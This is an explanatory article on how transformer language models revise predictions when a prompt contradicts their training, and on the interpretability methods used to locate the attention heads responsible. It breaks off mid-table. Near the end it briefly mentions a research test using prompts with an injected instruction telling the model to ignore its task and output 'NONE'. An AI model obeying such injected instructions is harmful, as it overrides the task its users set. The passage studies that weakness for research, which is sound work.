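# How language models revise predictions when the prompt contradicts what they learned in training

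## What happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Its prediction depends on both that training and the prompt, the text a user gives it, and the two can disagree. For example, if the prompt is "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", ordinary arithmetic gives 6, but both worked sums are one too high, and the same pattern gives 7 for the last sum. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tried longer prompts of this type on six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The altered sum they were looking for never appeared earlier in the prompt, so no model could succeed by copying it. All six models produced altered sums, and did so more often when the prompt contained more worked examples. With eight examples,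 Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) gave the altered sum nearly every time.

The *prior answer* (here, 6) is the answer the model would give based on its training, without the contradicting prompt. The *context answer* (here, 7) is the one that the examples or statements in the prompt point to. A *demonstration* is a worked example, including both input and output. *In-context learning* is when a model picks up a task from its prompt with no change to its parameters. Some researchers also use the term for the broader tendency of models to predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. The two effects overlap, but a component that matters a great deal for one can matter much less for the other.

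### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks) and assigns each token position a long vector of numbers, called the *residual stream*. At first this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer of the model in turn then processes the vector and adds its results to it.

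A layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position $i$. The head multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot product of query and key, suitably scaled, scores how well position $j$ matches. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head adds this to the residual stream at position $i$:

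$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. These two parts are separate, so a head can attend to a position because of one feature stored there and copy a different feature from it.

Each layer also has an *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, so information from the demonstrations can reach the last position only through attention. For this reason, researchers looking for what switches a model's answer from 6 to 7 have concentrated on attention heads.

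After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the prior answer minus that of the context answer. If 6 had a logit of 11 and 7 had a logit of 13, the difference would be −2, and 7 would be about seven times as probable as 6 (since $e^2 \approx 7.4$). Because the residual stream is a sum, we can estimate how much each head raises or lowers this difference.

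### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the induction head, the simplest known attention head that predicts from the prompt alone. If a text contains the tokens A B and A later appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. For example, if "Solheim" followed "Ingrid" on the first page, the head makes "Solheim" more likely after the next "Ingrid".

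This takes two heads in different layers. At the position of B, a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends one step back to A and writes a record of A into B's residual stream, which then encodes both B and the token before it. When the text reaches the second A, the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from the records the previous-token head left in the residual stream. The query for A matches the key at B, which records that A came before it, but not the key at the first A, which records some other token. The induction head therefore attends to B, and its values and output matrix copy B's identity into the current position and raise B's logit.

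A single head could not manage it. The score for a pair of positions depends only on what those two positions hold, and, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information at the outset. One-layer models accordingly never form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues turned this into an experiment by letting each head blend every key with the key one position earlier:

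$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The blend supplies information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they normally lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. GPT-2 seems to contain a variant in which the earlier head copies the *position* of the previous A, and the induction head attends to the position right after it.

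An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token A in the prompt and predicts the token B that followed it, even if A and B never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads using repeated strings of random tokens, where only the repetition helps predict the next token. This copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, which they analyze, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and a model predicts that "Potter" less well after it has formed induction heads than it did before.

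Literal copying would not produce 7, though. A head that copied the tokens after the earlier equals signs would promote 3 or 5. Ye and colleagues trace the 7 to heads that carry the operation "add one" instead of a token. The sentences in a classification prompt don't usually repeat word for word either, but a looser match could help there, in which a head attends to the token that followed something *similar* to A. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. One of them handled lines of text built on four templates, each line ending in a number for its template. When the next number was due, about 65% of the head's attention went to numbers from earlier lines with the same template. The same head also copied random strings, so it met the strict definition of an induction head. If the labels in a prompt are wrong, a head that matches loosely will promote wrong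 labels. Researchers call some late heads that do this "false induction heads".

### How much induction heads explain

Showing that a head can copy from the prompt does not show how much of in-context learning depends on it. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning in the broad sense, as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, here in natural-log units, or nats.)

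Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence for small models, with at most six layers. They ablated heads, meaning that they removed a head's contribution while running the model, and measured the in-context learning score again. In models made of attention alone, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. In small models that also have MLP layers, removing them clearly reduced it, but Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that these heads account for *most* of it only suggestive. Attention and MLP layers may produce part of the effect jointly, in which case the drop after ablation is not a simple measure of a head's importance. Removing most of the other heads appeared to *increase* in-context learning by this score, probably because copying has more room to improve predictions when the model has lost some of its ordinary predictive ability.

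Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models because of the cost, so their case for those models rests mostly on timing. In every model with more than one layer, the score jumped from below 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. The heads may have caused the jump, but the same pattern would appear if several mechanisms formed together. The researchers name other combinations of heads across layers as the most serious rival explanation. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which have 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for each small model.

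Later ablations suggest that induction heads matter less in larger models than earlier work had indicated, at least for few-shot tasks, where the model answers a question after a handful of demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with *function vector heads*, whose output encodes the demonstrated task. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap widened with model size. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when they removed heads at random. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three other models, with function vector heads mattering more for few-shot scores and induction heads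 mattering more for the drop in loss over a text, which Olsson and colleagues had measured.

The effect of removing an induction head also varies among small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head significantly impaired copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models but had weak or no effect in the GPT-2 family, and that removing the MLP layer next to it did comparable or greater damage. It seems safe to say that induction heads are one route from the prompt to the output. It remains unproven that they are the main route in large models, and for few-shot tasks this now looks doubtful.

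### Random labels and flipped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an early large test of what models take from demonstrations, suggested that whether their answers are correct hardly matters. It tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, scoring each in two ways, with 16 demonstrations at a time from up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. Using example texts from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey which labels are available, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer, while the link from input to label comes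 from training. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was an exception, losing nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the conclusion of Min and colleagues. They measured accuracy, meaning how often a model's top choice was right, and also the probability the model gave to the correct label. Random labels lowered that probability in almost every case where the model could do the task to begin with. They argued that accuracy alone hides these losses of confidence. They also found that the damage grows with model size and with the number of demonstrations, whereas Min and colleagues had used 16 demonstrations and only one model above 20 billion parameters. Some of the earlier scores may also have been so close to chance that random labels could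 not lower them much.

Flipped labels are a better test than random labels, which contain no rule for a model to follow. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", the prompt defines a consistent task that contradicts the learned one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in two-way classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below guessing.

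These results are more consistent with those of Min and colleagues than the main findings suggest. In tasks with two possible labels, flipping half of the labels makes them random, so the random-label condition is the midpoint of the flipping experiment. The largest model that Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, whose accuracy did not fall below chance in Wei and colleagues' experiment even with every label flipped. The effect of instruction training is also reversible. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models followed flipped labels much better after further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols for labels, although this training contained no flipped labels.

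Those models are several generations old, but *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi et al., 2024) found the same size trend in base and chat versions of other model families. The most informative recent test is in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which gave four sizes of Qwen3 base model prompts with twelve demonstrations. Each prompt appeared once with its natural labels and once with the labels flipped. The paper recorded a margin, defined as the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. A positive margin on a flipped prompt means that the model favors the label that the demonstrations support. Comparing the two versions of each prompt separates the pull of the demonstrations, $R$, from the pull of the words' ordinary meaning, $P$. The margin is $R+P$ with natural labels, where the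 two pulls agree, and $R-P$ with flipped labels, where they conflict. Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives $R$, and half their difference gives $P$.

| Qwen3 base model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, natural labels (nats) | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped labels (nats) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Pull of demonstrations, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
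| Pull of word meaning, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

The prior gets stronger as the models grow, but the effect of the demonstrations grows faster. The smallest model gives the two labels about equal probability, while the 8B model gives the flipped label nearly three times the probability of the other. In the instruction-tuned 4B model, the prior and the demonstrations both have about two and a half times as much effect as in the base model, so the ratio between them is nearly the same.

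Other recent results suggest that the override is not complete. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight inverted demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the inverted label on about half of the sentiment questions, so it neither consistently followed the prompt nor consistently resisted it. The paper's headline override rate of zero is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. Eight demonstrations may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. However, Kossen and colleagues found that performance on contradictory labels leveled off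 even when demonstrations filled the context window.

The effect also occurs with images and in models other than transformers. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) finds that demonstrations helped Qwen3-VL models answer from an image when training favoured a different answer, and that the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds that Mamba2, which has no attention heads, can learn consistently relabelled comprehension tasks from a prompt. Attention heads can therefore explain only how transformers do this, and architectures without them must do it some other way.

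### Three kinds of conflict

In all these tests, several examples in the prompt contradict how the model learned to do a task. The prompt doesn't include the new rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples and apply it to a new input.

A prompt can misstate a fact that the model learned in training. The literature calls this a knowledge conflict, or a context-memory conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about the capital. The model can produce the prompt's answer just by copying it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) separates this from conflict *within* a model's memory, which arises when the training text contained contradictory versions of a fact and so left the model without a stable prior answer. Earlier models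 often gave the learned answer despite the prompt, but in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting passage in roughly 94 to 100% of cases. Some of that may have little to do with what the passage claims, since the same paper cites work in which an irrelevant passage displaced the trained answer more than 60% of the time. Reasoning from a false premise is also much harder for models than repeating it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found accuracy close to the 50% baseline when a premise contradicted stored knowledge, with answers alternating between the stored fact and the stated one.

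Demonstrations can also contradict one another, and then the prompt supports more than one answer. When Kossen and colleagues changed the labelling rule partway through a prompt, the demonstrations nearer the question had more influence. The proportion of demonstrations supporting each answer also matters, but its effect isn't smooth. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave base models eight labelled descriptions of animals and then a description of a dog. Qwen3-8B never preferred "dog" when all eight labels were "cat", but it did so 42% of the time when seven were "cat" and one was "dog".

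Liu suggests that the tokens in the label position act as a list of permitted answers, and that the single "dog" puts that word back on the list. The result could also be read as a weighing of evidence in which a lone dissenting example counts for a surprising amount. To support the first reading, Liu cites prompts whose labels were a mixture of nonsense words. Four models placed 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words as a group and less than 0.2% on "dog".

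## How the responsible attention heads are found

The two interpretations of Liu's result are hard to tell apart by counting answers, because a model could reach the same answers either way. To learn how a prompt changes a prediction, researchers examine *activations*, the vectors that a model's components produce as it processes the prompt. They can read an activation to see what information it contains, or alter it to see whether the answer changes. Altering takes more computation, but reading alone cannot show that the model uses the information.

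Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed several of these methods in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which examines a task that involves no conflict. GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Across about 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average.

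### Reading an activation

The *logit lens* shows which tokens a model would predict if an intermediate vector were its final one. Researchers multiply the vector $z$ by the output matrix $W_U$ and apply a softmax:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U z)$$

Researchers can apply the model's unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see where 7 overtakes 6 on the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". They can also apply it to the output of a single head to see which tokens that head promotes. Wang and colleagues used a variant to check whether heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as though the head attended only to that name, and looked at the top five tokens. For three late heads, which they call name movers, those tokens included the name in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than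 20% for an average head.

The method assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these techniques, states that this assumption often holds for the residual stream, but less reliably for vectors inside a layer or in models whose representations shift considerably with depth.

A *linear probe* can detect information that does not correspond to any one output token. Researchers train this small classifier, $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_P z)$, to predict a label from an activation $z$ while the model stays fixed. The label might be whether the sums in a prompt are correct or one too high. If the probe predicts the label well, the activation contains that information, but later layers may not use it.

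Attention weights are also weak evidence of which heads cause a prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and others in which the heads with the highest attention weights were not the ones the model most depended on. A head that attends to wrong labels in a flipped prompt is therefore only a candidate for causing the revised prediction.

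### Removing a head

Ablation shows whether a model needs a head for a given behaviour. The result depends on what replaces the head's output.

*Zero ablation* sets a head's output to zero. Part of that output may be nearly the same on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it. Removing this constant part can push later activations outside their normal range. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repeat an earlier warning that zero ablation can break a model even when the ablated component is unimportant. They list Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads among the studies that used it.

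*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies among those prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. Similarly, averaging over prompts whose sums are all one too high would preserve "add one", and a head that carries this operation would look unimportant.

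The remaining option is to replace the head's output with its output on one other prompt. This removes only what differs between the two prompts, and the replacement is an activation that the model produces.

### Copying an activation from another prompt

Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to measure how much of a change in the answer passes through a component. For the sums, the consistent prompt could be "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=" and the conflict prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The researcher runs both, copies one head's output from the consistent run into the conflict run at the same position, and lets the later layers recompute. If $L$ is the logit difference, the share of the effect that the patch restores is

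$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{conflict}}}{L_{\text{consistent}} - L_{\text{conflict}}}$$

Suppose that $L$ is 6 on the consistent prompt, −2 on the conflict prompt and 2 after patching. The patch recovers 4 of the 8 logits that separate the prompts, or half of the effect. It also reverses the answer, since a positive $L$ means that the model gives 6 a higher logit than 7. A negative share would mean that the patch moved the model further towards 7. The shares for different heads need not add up to one, because the output of one head affects later heads.

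Patching in the opposite direction can give different results. If two heads each carry "add one" and either is enough to produce 7, replacing one of them in the conflict run changes little, because the other still adds one. But copying one of them from the conflict run into the consistent run may turn 6 into 7.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt with noise instead of writing a second one. Zhang and colleagues describe *causal tracing*, in which researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restore clean activations one at a time to see which bring the answer back. Noise destroys everything the model knows about the subject, whereas a matched prompt can change only one thing. With both methods, the heads identified depend on which contrast the researcher chooses and how they score the output.

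### Tracing the effect from head to head

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding to the final residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what a later head attends to or copies. Ordinary activation patching does not separate these effects. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. To measure direct effects on the logits, they let the replaced output pass through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through any other attention head.

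They then worked backwards from the answer. The three name movers had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name, while two other heads had a direct effect against it. Next they patched the connections into the name movers' *queries* and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. The *values* of those four heads depended on earlier heads that detect the repetition, including two induction heads.

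These two heads passed the usual test on repeated random tokens, but in this task their output signaled where the repeated name had first appeared. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the repetition-detecting heads from sentences with that position changed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the four later heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. A head's ability to copy tokens is therefore not enough to show what it contributes on a particular prompt.

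### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, few enough to patch one at a time, but it has 32,491 connections between components by Hanna and colleagues' count. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all these patches at once.

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the current prompt and $a_{\text{other}}$ its activation on the other prompt. If we hold everything else fixed and treat $L$ as a function of this one activation, a Taylor expansion gives

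$$L(a_{\text{other}}) = L(a) + (a_{\text{other}}-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + \tfrac12 (a_{\text{other}}-a)^{\top} H\,(a_{\text{other}}-a) + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Dropping everything after the linear term leaves the estimate

$$\Delta L \approx (a_{\text{other}}-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) also uses activations and gradients, but to estimate the effect of each connection between components. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

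The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects correlated only weakly with those from real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. The estimate can also miss an effect almost entirely where the response *saturates*, or levels off. For example, suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, so that the weight on one of them is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the gap between their scores. If $s$ is 8 on the current prompt and −2 on the other, patching lowers the weight from nearly 1 to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. But the slope at $s = 8$ is only about 0.0003, so the linear estimate is a fall of just 0.003, and the head's estimated effect is close to zero even though patching moves most of its attention to the other position.

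*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. One is saturated attention, a problem it avoids by recomputing the softmax when patching queries and keys. The other is that large positive and negative effects can cancel out.

Hanna and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the invented example, the average slope at $s = 0, 2, 4, 6$ and 8 is 0.075, which gives an estimated fall of 0.75, much closer to the true 0.88. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. The score for a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

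$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the current and the other prompt, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. Five steps were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG selected connections that reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. Selecting connections by real activation patching still worked better on some tasks.

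Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the whole network's response was between 2 and 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based on the component alone made the estimates worse. They instead divide the size of the quadratic term in the expansion above by that of the linear estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the omitted term could double the estimate or cancel it. Correcting in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the estimates can be this far off, gradient scores are best used to shortlist heads, which researchers then patch directly.

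The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 use smaller units than attention heads. An auxiliary network learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sparse set of *features*, each ideally representing one recognisable concept, and the graph shows how these features influence one another on a single prompt. This can reveal what information passes between components, whereas head-level methods reveal only that information passes. However, the auxiliary network reproduces the activations imperfectly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors may accumulate until the reconstruction departs from the original model.

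### When a set of heads counts as a circuit

Once researchers have a list of heads, they need to know whether those heads account for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference (here, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one) after ablating everything outside $C$.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56, which means that it retained 87% of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues put different tasks on a common scale with

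$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on the original and the altered prompts. This has the same form as the share that a patch restores. Ye and colleagues also report a faithfulness score for their off-by-one circuit.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out heads that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, though they had expected the task to fail. The researchers selected eight of these *backup* heads, only four of which had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because dropout randomly disabled parts of it during training, but they did not test this.

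*Completeness* is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model equally, so that

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small. Suppose that a model contains two identical groups of heads and that either group can produce the answer. One group on its own is a faithful circuit. But if we remove that group, the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other group.

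*Minimality* requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because a backup head may appear useless until the heads it backs up are gone.

All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness criterion was harder to meet. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits when they searched for the worst subsets. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It came within 0.1 logits of the full model but was easier to prove incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit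 contains all the heads involved.

Compensation also makes the ablation results for induction heads harder to interpret. The small losses that Yin and Steinhardt saw after removing these heads from larger models might mean that the heads contribute little, or that other heads compensated for them. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads perform the same function, removing only one has little effect, which suggests that neither matters, even though removing both can have a large effect.

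### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

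The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

The circuits only had to give the right outputs, so some of the 85 may contain neurons that a minimality test would remove. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate. They also acknowledge that these are toy networks with no attention heads, and that language models may differ. Still, the result undermines the inference that if a circuit reproduces a behaviour, it must be how the model produces that behaviour. All these circuits come from the same trained network, so this ambiguity is separate from any variation between training runs.

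### A stress test of claims about heads

Researchers often assign a role to a head when removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether a head that meets all three conditions also carries an operation that works in another prompt.

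The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (7B), Llama-3 (8B) and Mistral (7B). The questions covered five families (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times), with factual questions as a control. Quirke zeroed each head and looked for those whose removal hurt performance on one family more than on the others. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, Quirke found a set of five heads with a clearly selective effect. Probes on these sets distinguished the families with 76 to 93% accuracy.

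Quirke then restored a removed head's activation, either throughout the question or only where the model produces the answer. Finally, Quirke copied the activation into a matched question that called for a different operation, such as from a question that adds hours to one that subtracts them. If the head carries "add", the model should now answer the second question by adding. Quirke used controls to check for other explanations, such as the activation carrying over only the first question's context or answer. The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations outside the factual control.

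| Model and question family | Head | Share of damage repaired by restoring it in the question | Effect of transfer on the log-probability of the other operation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
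| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

The Qwen head failed its control test. Copying its activation from a question with the *same* operation raised the score even more, by 1.338, so the patch was moving general context, not addition in particular. Three other cases, all from Mistral, also failed, and Quirke found no head that passed all four tests.

This could mean that the heads do not carry a portable operation, or that the test cannot detect one. To find out, Quirke injected a function vector into Qwen on prompts that left the task unspecified, and success rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. In a small transformer trained from scratch, the method did override an explicit instruction, but in only one of three training runs. The other two never formed a strong state of the kind the method was meant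 to move. Quirke therefore does not claim that the operation is absent, since it may be in MLP layers, in the residual stream or in groups of heads that the experiments did not cover.

The conclusion is that removal, readability and repair together are not evidence of a reusable operation, and that claiming one requires a transfer test with matched controls. Quirke's prompts contained no false demonstrations. For a head that supposedly carries "add one", a comparable test would copy the head's output into a prompt of ordinary sums and check whether the answers rise by one. The control would be a patch from another prompt of ordinary sums that has the same answer.

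## Flipped labels and the heads that copy them

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens and ablation to find where wrong labels take effect in a model. They used 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, topics, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, plus a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model sorts words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. Their 11 models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, and three were instruction-tuned.

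In the misleading prompts, every class took the label of another class, consistently within each prompt. If a prompt labeled one plant "sport", it labeled every plant that way. For a new plant, the prior answer is then "plant" and the context answer is "sport". Halawi and colleagues call these swapped labels *permuted labels*. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset at each prompt length, up to 40 demonstrations.

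A model may favour one label whatever the input, which makes raw accuracy erratic. On a paraphrase dataset, for instance, one model tended to give "True" a high probability for both classes. Halawi and colleagues therefore used a calibrated accuracy. With two classes, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 when half the labels were correct. A model could lose accuracy because it follows the permuted labels or because the prompt disrupts its predictions. Nine of the datasets have more than two labels, which makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. On those datasets, GPT-J predicted the permuted label more often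 as demonstrations were added, reaching twice the initial rate at 40.

With shorter prompts, models can choose a label that is neither true nor inverted more often than they copy the inverted one. Krishna Kumar gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight inverted demonstrations from AG News, which has four topics. The model chose the true topic 43.9% of the time and the inverted one 20.8%, below the 25% expected by chance. In the remaining 35% of cases, it chose one of the other two topics, which neither its training nor the prompt supported.

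### The critical layer

When Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer, accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with permuted labels rose together at first. The two then diverged at some depth, and accuracy with permuted labels began to fall. They call this depth the *critical layer* and define it as the layer at which the gap first reaches half its final size. It lies between layers 13 and 14 (of 28) in GPT-J for all but two datasets, around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

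"Overthinking the Truth" uses the term *overthinking* for the loss of accuracy in later layers. On permuted prompts, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than its final one on 15 of 16 datasets, counting Unnatural and a variant of one sentiment task. For the other models, stopping early helped on 11 to 16 datasets. The reported stopping layer ranges from 5 in Pythia-6.9B to 36 in GPT2-XL, so some of the advantage may come from picking a favourable layer for each model. In a preliminary test on prompts with an injected instruction to ignore the task and output "NONE", GPT-NeoX also did better when stopped early.

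Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of late attention heads, late MLP layers or both to zero to find which components cause the decline. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy (%) over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | No late heads | No late MLPs | Neither |
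|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
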